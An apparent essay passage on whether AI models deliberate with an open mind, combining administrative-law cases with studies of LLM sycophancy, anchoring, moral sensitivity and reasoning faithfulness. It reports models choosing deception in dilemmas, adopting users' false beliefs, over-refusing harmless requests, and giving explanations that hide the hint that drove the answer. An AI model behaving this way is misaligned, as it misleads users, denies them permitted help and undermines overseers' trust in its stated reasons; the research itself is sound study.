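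*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to an argument rather than to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" After each of seven models had answered a question correctly, it was given a written case for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B changed its answer in 17.5% of these trials, GPT-5.1 in 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B in 97.3%. Every model was more likely to switch when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average. That is a poor reason to change one's mind, since the content was the same. However, the models were tested with reasoning switched off. The study also used only arguments for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly.

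Reasoning does not always protect a model from a user's mistake. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that three models were more likely to adopt a user's false belief with reasoning switched on when their original answer had been uncertain. The rate reached 56.1% for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao. Lee's challenge only expressed doubt, but these users gave a specific wrong answer, and the models may have used the extra reasoning to find support for it.

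*SWAY* (2026) comes closest to testing models with both good and bad objections. It had models work out their answer assuming the opposite of what the user assumed, before giving a final one. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, and Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 in one condition. A model that always gave the same answer would also score near zero, so *SWAY* then added factual evidence for or against the claim, and the answers still responded to it. The High Court of Australia asked the same of the Minister, although a factual question is much easier than a judgment of character.

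### Does more reasoning loosen an anchor?

A number can sway a decision even when the people deciding keep an open mind. If a lawyer demands ten million in damages, the award may be higher than if the lawyer had demanded one million, even if the ten million figure had no basis. Psychologists call this anchoring. A common view is that fast intuition produces anchoring and slower thought can correct it, which implies that a reasoning model should show less of it the longer it reasons.

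Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios covering anchoring and five other biases. Each scenario had a plain version and one with an irrelevant feature added, such as an arbitrary number. Seven models from four families chose answers on a scale, ten times for each version and setting, for 12,350 calls in all. The bias score was

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

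where μ_C and μ_T are the average answers to the plain and altered versions, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their scores were slightly further from zero, by 0.031, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163, a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. It was the only one of the six biases that went in the same direction as in people. Rewording a choice as a gain or a loss also moved the models, but in the opposite direction to people.

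Asking the models to repeat every number in the scenario before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and fell just short of statistical significance.

The amount of reasoning varied less than Kraishan intended. He requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but at the highest limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about very long deliberation. The study also used only five scenarios per bias, though the anchoring result is hard to dismiss because seven models agreed on it.

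Irrelevant numbers can sway human judges too. In a 2001 experiment, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked American magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a meritless claim that the case was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, and the others about $1.25 million. Kraishan tested no people and used a different scale, so the two experiments cannot show whether judges or models anchor more. But they give reason to doubt that either can disregard an irrelevant number simply by thinking about the case.

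### When reasoning changes the answer but the arguments may not

Reasoning had a clearer effect on honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth had a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

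Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest in every model family tested, and longer reasoning generally helped more. People tend to become less honest when they deliberate. The paper cites experiments in which time pressure made people more honest, which suggests that deliberation gives them a chance to talk themselves into lying.

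To test whether the result arose because the models found good arguments for honesty, the researchers cut off reasoning traces from Gemma 27B just before they revealed the decision and had another model predict the ending. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which is close to chance. The traces did contain some information about the decision, since on these figures a prediction of deception would have been right about 95% of the time. But nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed about a thousand words that seemed to be heading towards honesty. Many of these traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

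Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. When they paraphrased the dilemma, generated a new reasoning trace or added random noise to the model's internal activity, deceptive answers flipped far more often than honest ones. When they forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning, they found that the model stayed with deceptive answers for shorter stretches than honest ones. Some models became more honest when told to reason, even before they had written any reasoning. In the researchers' explanation, writing a long trace repeatedly disturbs the model's internal state, and the model tends to end up at the more stable answer.

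The evidence fits that account but does not rule out a role for the arguments. The experiment also measured what models recommend, not what they would do. If the account is right, it matters for the law on prejudgment, because a model that moved from "revoke" to "retain" would seem to have kept an open mind about the nurse but might have drifted to "retain" whatever the rehabilitation report said. In another model, the stable answer might be "revoke".

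## Responding to relevant reasons and ignoring irrelevant ones

A decision-maker can read the whole file with an open mind and still decide on the wrong grounds. Suppose the nursing board hears both sides and then lets the nurse keep working because the nurse reminds the chair of a niece. The board has acted on an irrelevant reason. If it instead revokes the licence without asking whether the treatment worked, it has ignored a relevant one. Courts can set aside either kind of decision if someone can show what happened.

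### What the law makes relevant

The leading Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), concerned a uranium deposit called Ranger 68. A mining company had found it on land in the Northern Territory that Aboriginal groups were claiming as traditional owners. At the inquiry into the claim, the company's witness was vague about the deposit's location, and his answers suggested it was in the middle of the exploration area. The commissioner recommended granting a land trust the eastern corner, where the deposit actually lay, and commented that this limited the possible harm to the company.

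The company told the minister the deposit's true location and later contacted his successor. A third minister approved the grant after reading a departmental summary that mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's letters. The High Court ruled against him unanimously. The statute required him to consider the harm to the company, so he also had to consider information that corrected the commissioner's account of it.

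Under Justice Mason's general rule, a decision-maker errs by leaving out a consideration only if the law requires, rather than merely allows, them to consider it. If a statute doesn't fully list the required considerations, courts infer the rest from its subject matter, scope and purpose, which may also forbid some considerations. An omission too minor to affect the outcome doesn't count as an error. The decision-maker is again mostly free to decide how much weight to give each consideration, unless the result is one that no reasonable person would have reached.

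American courts apply a similar test to federal agencies, based on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which the road safety agency thought could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency decided that the rule would cost about $1 billion for little benefit, and rescinded it.

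The agency had responded to a relevant change in the facts, but that change was a reason to reject only detachable belts, and the agency could have required airbags instead. A lower court found that the agency had not considered this option at all, and the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. According to the Court, an agency normally acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". It also normally acts unlawfully if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or if its decision is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

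Documents can reveal a missing consideration, as the summary did in the uranium case. They help much less if the board mentioned the rehabilitation report but would have decided the same way without it, and not at all if the niece was the deciding factor and nobody wrote that down. To find out, someone would have to change one feature of the case and see whether the decision changed.

### Changing the reasons and watching the decision

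Philosophers use this kind of counterfactual test to decide when people are responsible for what they do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the best-known version. On their view, people are responsible for an act if it comes from their own way of deciding (roughly what they call a "mechanism") and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The test keeps the way of deciding the same, imagines different reasons, and asks what the person would do. A pickpocket who would stop if a police officer were watching passes the test, but someone with a compulsion that no reason could stop fails it.

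Fischer and Ravizza distinguish between recognising reasons, which they call receptivity, and acting on them, which they call reactivity. They set a stricter requirement for receptivity. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. But the person only has to act on a sufficient reason in one possible situation, since people often know what they should do and fail to do it. The pattern matters because isolated responses to reasons can be bizarre. If the board would keep a nurse who had been off drugs for two years but not one who had been off them for three, all else equal, it would be responding to the length of recovery without treating recovery as a reason.

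A decision-maker should therefore pass two checks. If D(x) is the decision in case x, then

D(x + r) ≠ D(x), where r is a relevant change strong enough to tip the balance

D(x + i) = D(x), where i is an irrelevant change

Neither check is enough alone. A board that revoked every licence would always pass the second, because irrelevant details would never change its decision. A board that tossed a coin would often pass the first, because its decision would often happen to change when the relevant facts did. A model could pass both checks without being responsible for anything on Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires more.

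### A likeable defendant

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether judges respond to precedent, a legally relevant reason, and ignore a defendant's likeability, an irrelevant one. They gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the case was based on a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically.

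The judges responded to the portrayal of the defendant rather than the precedent, the opposite of what the law requires. Law students in the same experiment followed the precedent and ignored the portrayal.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. As with the students, precedent affected its decisions strongly and sympathy did not. They then tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

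On these two checks, the model did better than the judges, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment had fewer than eight judges per version on average, so it could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Posner himself has said that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges only "at the margins", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The experiment also compared 31 different people with GPT-4o, which is a single decision-maker no matter how many times it is run. And because the case was based on a real one, the model's training data may have included the tribunal's judgment or commentary on it.

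### Which state's law?

Posner and Saran later compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). In the case they used, someone gives a friend a lift, the car crashes, and the friend is hurt. The court has to decide which state's law governs the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule typically requires the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard typically calls for the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which leaves more to the judge's discretion.

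GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. If the choice was between only two states' laws, random guessing would have been right about half the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One could defend the judges who departed from the "correct" answer under the standard, because reasonable people can disagree about which state has the closest connection. That defence is much weaker for the rule, where judges also made mistakes. Posner says some of the judges' errors were factual. Still, a choice-of-law problem suits a model well, because the doctrine is written down and the relevant facts are few. Whether a nurse has recovered is a less clear-cut question, and models' answers to other legal questions can change from one run to the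 next.

### Does strict rule-following show deliberation?

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one that applies the law and disregards everything else. In one respect, this is what we should want. The law determines which reasons count, and it rightly excludes likeability, since otherwise charming defendants would do better than awkward ones who did the same thing. GPT-4o's decisions also changed with the precedent, so it was not just repeating one answer.

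Posner and Saran are less impressed. They write, in a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Norton, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and infer that it is a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do. Posner made the same point in 2026 when he asked an audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

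I would not hire the students either, but the argument about them is weak.

Professionals are better than students at many things, but not every difference between them counts in the professionals' favour. Years as a judge may also make people careless about precedent. A flattering portrait of a man accused of war crimes does not make his conviction a bad outcome, so a judge who is more lenient because of it is not correcting a flaw in the law.

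The objection is partly right. Applying a clear rule to clear facts can be mere calculation, like adding up points under the nursing board's imaginary rulebook. Deliberation matters more when a rule produces a result that its makers would not have wanted. The two experiments varied precedent, sympathy and the type of legal test, so they don't show whether a model would detect such a result.

An experiment called "Blind Refusal" comes closer. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes how Lazar and two other researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. They based the cases on requests from online forums and left out any in which helping could cause harm. They also included control requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok went along with the harmless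 requests and with many obviously harmful ones. Claude and Gemini told the two kinds apart better, though they also defended some bad rules.

The GPT models and Grok gave opposite answers but shared a fault. The reasons for or against the rule had little effect on their answers. Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, blames the models' later training, not a lack of ability. Refusing to help a user is different from judging a case, but a judge with the GPT models' habit would enforce a rule even when there was an excellent reason for an exception.

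### The facsimile problem

A model can also give the right answer without basing it on the relevant reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Nothing about how language models are built guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

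In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare ethical reasoning to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would be bad at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. In ethics, the difference between predicting people's answers and reasoning well is harder to spot, because models have trained on the standard dilemmas and a great deal of commentary about them.

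Haas and colleagues name two other challenges. One is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations can bear on a case and their importance depends on context. A UAB Reporter (2026) article about one of the researchers, the philosopher Joshua May, gives the example of lying to your spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The other challenge is moral pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so there is often no single set of correct answers. A better-designed test cannot fix that, and the researchers suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

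They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are meant to expose imitation, for instance with cases the model is unlikely to have seen. One of their examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother, which could happen if a man donated sperm so that his son and daughter-in-law could have a baby. The case sounds like incest but is not, so a model that relied on familiar patterns might condemn it for the wrong reason.

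Confirmatory tests look for positive evidence that the right considerations produced the answer. Testers can look for evidence both for and against this by putting relevant and irrelevant details into the same scenario and seeing which ones change the answer. They should also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May does not think current models have moral competence but says future ones might.

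*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) develops another adversarial test. Scholars of argument have catalogued common types of argument and the critical questions each one invites. An appeal to an expert, for example, invites the question of whether the expert works in the right field. The test puts such questions to a model about its own moral arguments, on the theory that a facsimile will fail when someone challenges the individual steps. But the model's training text is full of people answering objections, so a good enough facsimile might have learned to do that too. Researchers can't yet settle the matter by looking inside the model, because they can trace some causes in smaller models but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rested on the morally important considerations.

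### Finding what matters when nobody has marked it

When the board reads a real case file, it has to work out for itself which facts are relevant. It has to notice, for example, that a line about a missed drug test, deep in the rehabilitation report, matters more than the nurse's taste in music. Philosophers call this ability moral sensitivity. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical abilities published between 2020 and 2025. Only one gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant details. Nearly all the others used scenarios whose writers had already picked out those details.

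*Discerning What Matters* tested how much difference this makes. In the first of two experiments, six models from 2024 and early 2025 analysed 12 published dilemmas, and so did members of the public. Another 590 people then compared the analyses in pairs. The researchers used a standard model of contests, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score β. The probability that competitor i beats competitor j is

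P = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

and the human answers had a score of zero. On identifying the morally relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33, which means that raters would prefer it to the human answer about 58% of the time. Four of the six models beat the human answers on this question, and none did significantly worse.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the important features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored −0.35, which means its answer would beat a human answer about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also scored below the human answers, while the other three models were about level with them. The models were no worse than people at linking features to reasons or at drawing a conclusion, so their weak point was noticing which features mattered.

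The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma. The raters also scored professional philosophers no higher than members of the public, which could mean that ordinary people are good at analysing dilemmas or that the raters could not recognise a better analysis.

Later work by Lazar's group is more favourable to the models. For an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain, and the models' analyses met only about 60–75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. When three leading models also wrote checklists, their checklists covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points.

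Models clearly know a great deal about what can matter morally. But this measure has no penalty for listing things that don't matter, so it is a poor measure of discernment. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 81.2% with its checklists but only 54.4% with its essays. Its checklist score is so close to those of the best models that the test probably rewards long lists.

The same small model did badly when irrelevant material could influence its choices. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral dilemmas. A story might describe a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and had no bearing on the dilemma. They then measured

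M = p(f) / (p(f) + p(v))

where p(f) is the probability that the model chooses the action that follows a moral rule, and p(v) the probability that it chooses the one that violates it. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced M for Llama 3.2 3B by more than 30% on average. A model can evidently list most of what philosophers consider relevant and still let a bad smell affect its choice.

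But the extra text may simply have confused Llama, rather than affecting its mood, since pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, changed far less, and the stories had no significant effect on how it judged other people's behaviour. Human behaviour may shift in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute some of this research.

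Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested how distractions affected eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added noise. The noise was one of Shaw's stories, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A separate program turned the features into vectors, sets of numbers that represent meaning, and scored how closely the two lists matched, with 1 being an exact match. Lists from unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average, while lists from the same case with and without noise scored between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

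Lazar's conclusion that the models "see right through the noise" is too strong. As the study acknowledges, a model that produced the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The newer models may well be better at noticing what matters, but their cases were also easier than those in *Discerning What Matters*. The researchers favoured cases that scored highly for morally charged words, whereas the earlier study had removed such words. The newer study also only asked the models to name the relevant features, not to decide anything.

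### Does a stronger reason count for more?

Adding noise can only show whether a model ignores what it should ignore. In "Incoherent Values", another experiment that Lazar describes, researchers tested whether a relevant reason counts for more as it gets stronger. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differed only in how much of some good or bad feature they contained. One could imagine a ladder that runs from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If wₖ is the share of choices that version k wins against the same rival, a coherent model should give

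w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w₇

When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when their choices were tested, the best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to that order, and a model with only the first stage of training scored 10%. Some of the lapses may be due to chance, because with only 20 choices the share can vary randomly by ten percentage points or more. Lazar suspects that models are most coherent on subjects close to their later training, but has not yet tested this.

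The ladders check for the regular pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, and the nursing board could build one for its own model. It could give the model the same file many times, changing only how long the nurse had been off drugs, and count how often the model answered "revoke" at each length of time. If the count fell steadily from six months to two years and then rose at three, the nurse would have good grounds to doubt that the model was treating recovery as a reason.

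## Giving the reasons that really produced the decision

When a nursing board revokes a licence, the nurse gets a written explanation, and any appeal starts from it. Suppose the board writes that the nurse is a danger to patients, but its members voted to revoke the licence because the hospital had threatened to complain to the governor. An appeal court might find enough evidence of danger in the file to uphold the decision, and the nurse would have spent the appeal answering an argument that hadn't persuaded any of the board's members.

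Courts could try to prevent this by asking the board members under oath why they voted as they did, but courts in the United States almost never do.

### Why courts rarely question the decision-maker

The rule comes from a long dispute over the fees that market agencies charged at the Kansas City Stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture ordered lower rates in 1933, the agencies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court four times. The trial court held over half a million dollars in disputed fees in its account. In the last round, it let the agencies question the Secretary at length about how he had reached his conclusions, including how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The agencies emphasised a memorandum in their favour that he had disregarded.

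In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that the Secretary's task resembled a judge's, and nobody may cross-examine judges about how they decided a case. Federal courts have followed the rule since. In *Franklin Savings v. Ryan* (1991), an appeals court said that officials can be made to testify about their mental processes only in "extraordinary circumstances".

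Frankfurter based the rule on the principle that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. The rule also has a practical advantage, because almost every losing party would like to question the person who ruled against them.

Justice Owen Roberts's dissent shows a drawback of the rule. The Secretary had issued a new order in 1939 and said he had taken account of changes in the market since 1933. Yet the order contained exactly the same rates as the old one and, with one trivial exception, repeated every finding about costs to the fourth decimal place. Roberts thought it obvious that the Secretary had not considered the changes, but the majority was satisfied that he had weighed them and found they made no difference.

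Roberts did not need the Secretary's testimony to make this argument. He compared two documents, and *Morgan* leaves courts free to do that.

### When the stated reason is a pretext

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. Several states, cities and campaign groups sued.

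Soon afterwards, Ross filed a second memorandum disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time, and that his department had asked the Department of Justice whether it would make the request. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) sets out what those documents and some later evidence showed. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentioned voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When they did not help, he asked whether Ross could add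 the question without a request from anyone. The civil rights lawyers at the Department of Justice showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Department of Justice's letter requesting the data. The Department of Justice then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting it.

The Court held that the evidence before Ross was sufficient to support his decision. But it also held, by five votes to four, that his only stated reason seemed "contrived", and it sent the matter back to his department. Agencies have to explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine the real reasons for them, and an invented reason defeats that purpose.

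This rule is narrower than it may sound. According to the Court, an official may take office already wanting a particular result, look for legal support for it, and have political reasons that never appear in the explanation. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. Ross lost because his stated reason seemed to have played almost no part in the decision. The order of events was strong evidence of this, since a reason that arises after a decision cannot have produced it.

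Justice Thomas, writing for three of the dissenters, pointed out that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had additional reasons, and he feared that opponents of every controversial policy would now look for bad motives. Justice Alito went further, denying in a passage quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* that judges have any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones.

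Thomas's fear looks exaggerated, because few challengers will see 12,000 pages of an agency's internal documents. The ruling has the opposite weakness, since an official who settles on a good rationale early and keeps the search for it out of writing will probably not be caught.

### Reasons in someone else's words

Sometimes someone else drafts the decision-maker's stated reasons. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985, a 39-year-old schoolteacher had applied to run a city's recreation programme. The four men on the hiring committee chose a 24-year-old man, and the only woman on the committee voted for the teacher. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that the teacher had suffered sex discrimination. He then asked her side to draft detailed findings, and let the city object to the draft before he issued his own.

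An appeals court scrutinised the findings closely, partly because the winning side had drafted them. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a winner's draft word for word, but held that even then the findings count as the judge's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The judge in this case had also set out the essential findings himself before anyone wrote a draft, the city had replied at length, and the final version differed considerably from the draft.

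LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects cases in which other courts were less forgiving. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a Maine judge asked the winning side to draft the findings but didn't say why it had won. The evidence was long and conflicting, so the lawyer could only guess at the judge's reasons. Maine's highest court set the judgment aside.

In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a judge copied about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its spelling mistakes and its references to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. The appeals court was certain that he had read the brief, because he had made about 94 changes to it, but it objected that the resulting findings were inadequate.

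American judges are stricter about the opinion, the part of a judgment that explains why one side won. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected an opinion that copied one side's proposed opinion nearly word for word. Another appeals court explained in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that a judge who adopts a whole brief hides which of its arguments were persuasive and why the opposing ones failed.

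The most extreme example comes from Canada. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, the judge awarded them about $4 million. Of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment, he had copied 321 almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he wrote 40 himself and combined his own words with the plaintiffs' in the other seven. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

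The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously reversed that order. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces passages from its reasons. The law presumes that judges have done their job, and only strong evidence can rebut that. The challenger has to show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge "did not put her mind to" the issues. Copying can be evidence of that, but it is not enough by itself. Acknowledging the source would not show that the judge had considered the issues, since a judge can credit a passage without having thought about it. In this case, the judge had written some paragraphs of his own and rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had considered the rest.

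The Supreme Court then found serious errors in the copied judgment and cleared every defendant except one obstetrician. That does not prove that the judge failed to think, but it gives some reason to doubt the presumption that the judge did.

The English judge Sir Stephen Sedley raised a different objection in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), in a passage a reader quotes on Slaw. He argued that a judgment should explain to the losing side why it lost, and that a copy of the winner's argument rarely does so, even if it matches the judge's own thinking exactly.

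The same questions arise when a judge signs a draft written by a language model. The judge in *Anderson* outlined his findings first, so a court could tell what the drafter had added. A judge who types only "write a judgment dismissing this claim" is closer to the one in *Clifford v. Klein*, because the model has to supply the reasons. Evidence would be harder to find, though, because a party's brief is on the court file for anyone to compare with the judgment, while no one can count a judge's changes to a model's draft unless someone kept the draft.

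### How well people know their own reasons

All these rules assume that an honest decision-maker can state the reasons that produced the decision. Psychologists have doubted this since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made a difference.

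Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, was closer to a board's work. Students read a job applicant's file and judged what she was like. The researchers varied several facts in the file, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, so they could compare each fact's real effect on the judgments with the effect the students thought it had. The students' reports bore little relation to the real effects, except for judgments of her intelligence. But the reports closely matched the guesses of other people who were only asked how such facts would influence someone.

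Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a decision by applying a common-sense theory about what usually influences people, rather than by observing what caused the decision. These explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experiments asked people for something they could not know. The researchers measured the effect by comparing responses to different versions of the file, but each student read only one version. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked and when. People who think aloud during a task can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but they are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings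 result. Shoppers who work from left to right and slightly favour the latest pair may truthfully say that they liked its feel, in which case position would affect their choice only indirectly.

Experiments on choice blindness are harder to dismiss. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

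The effect extends to moral questions. In a 2012 experiment by Hall and colleagues, people filled in a survey about moral principles, and a trick with the paper reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When they discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) showed that people can do better with help. They repeated the experiment with photographs, but before revealing the swap, an interviewer took some participants slowly back through the moment of choosing. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% among those without the interview.

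None of these experiments tested judges writing reasons over several weeks, and picking a face matters less than revoking a licence. But the experiments do weaken the case for cross-examining officials, because the Secretary of Agriculture might have answered every question honestly and still been wrong about why he kept the old rates.

### Planting a hint

Ericsson and Simon's distinction gives some reason to trust reasoning models, since their traces are more like thinking aloud than like explanations given afterwards. Researchers can test whether a trace is faithful much as Nisbett and Bellows tested students.

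Suppose a researcher gives a model the nurse's file and it outputs "retain". The researcher then adds that the board's chair favours revocation, and the output changes to "revoke". If this happens far more often than chance would explain, the addition caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the chair's view. If the trace covers only the thefts and the rehabilitation report, it omits the reason that changed the decision.

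Miles Turpin and colleagues carried out an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one setup, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question. Hints like this one reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer mentioned the hint.

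The researchers also gave the models ambiguous stories about two people who differed in race, for example, with weak evidence against one of them, and then swapped the evidence. A model sometimes accused the same person both times, citing whichever evidence supported the accusation. Each explanation would have looked reasonable alone, so the model's reliance on a stereotype was visible only when the two were compared.

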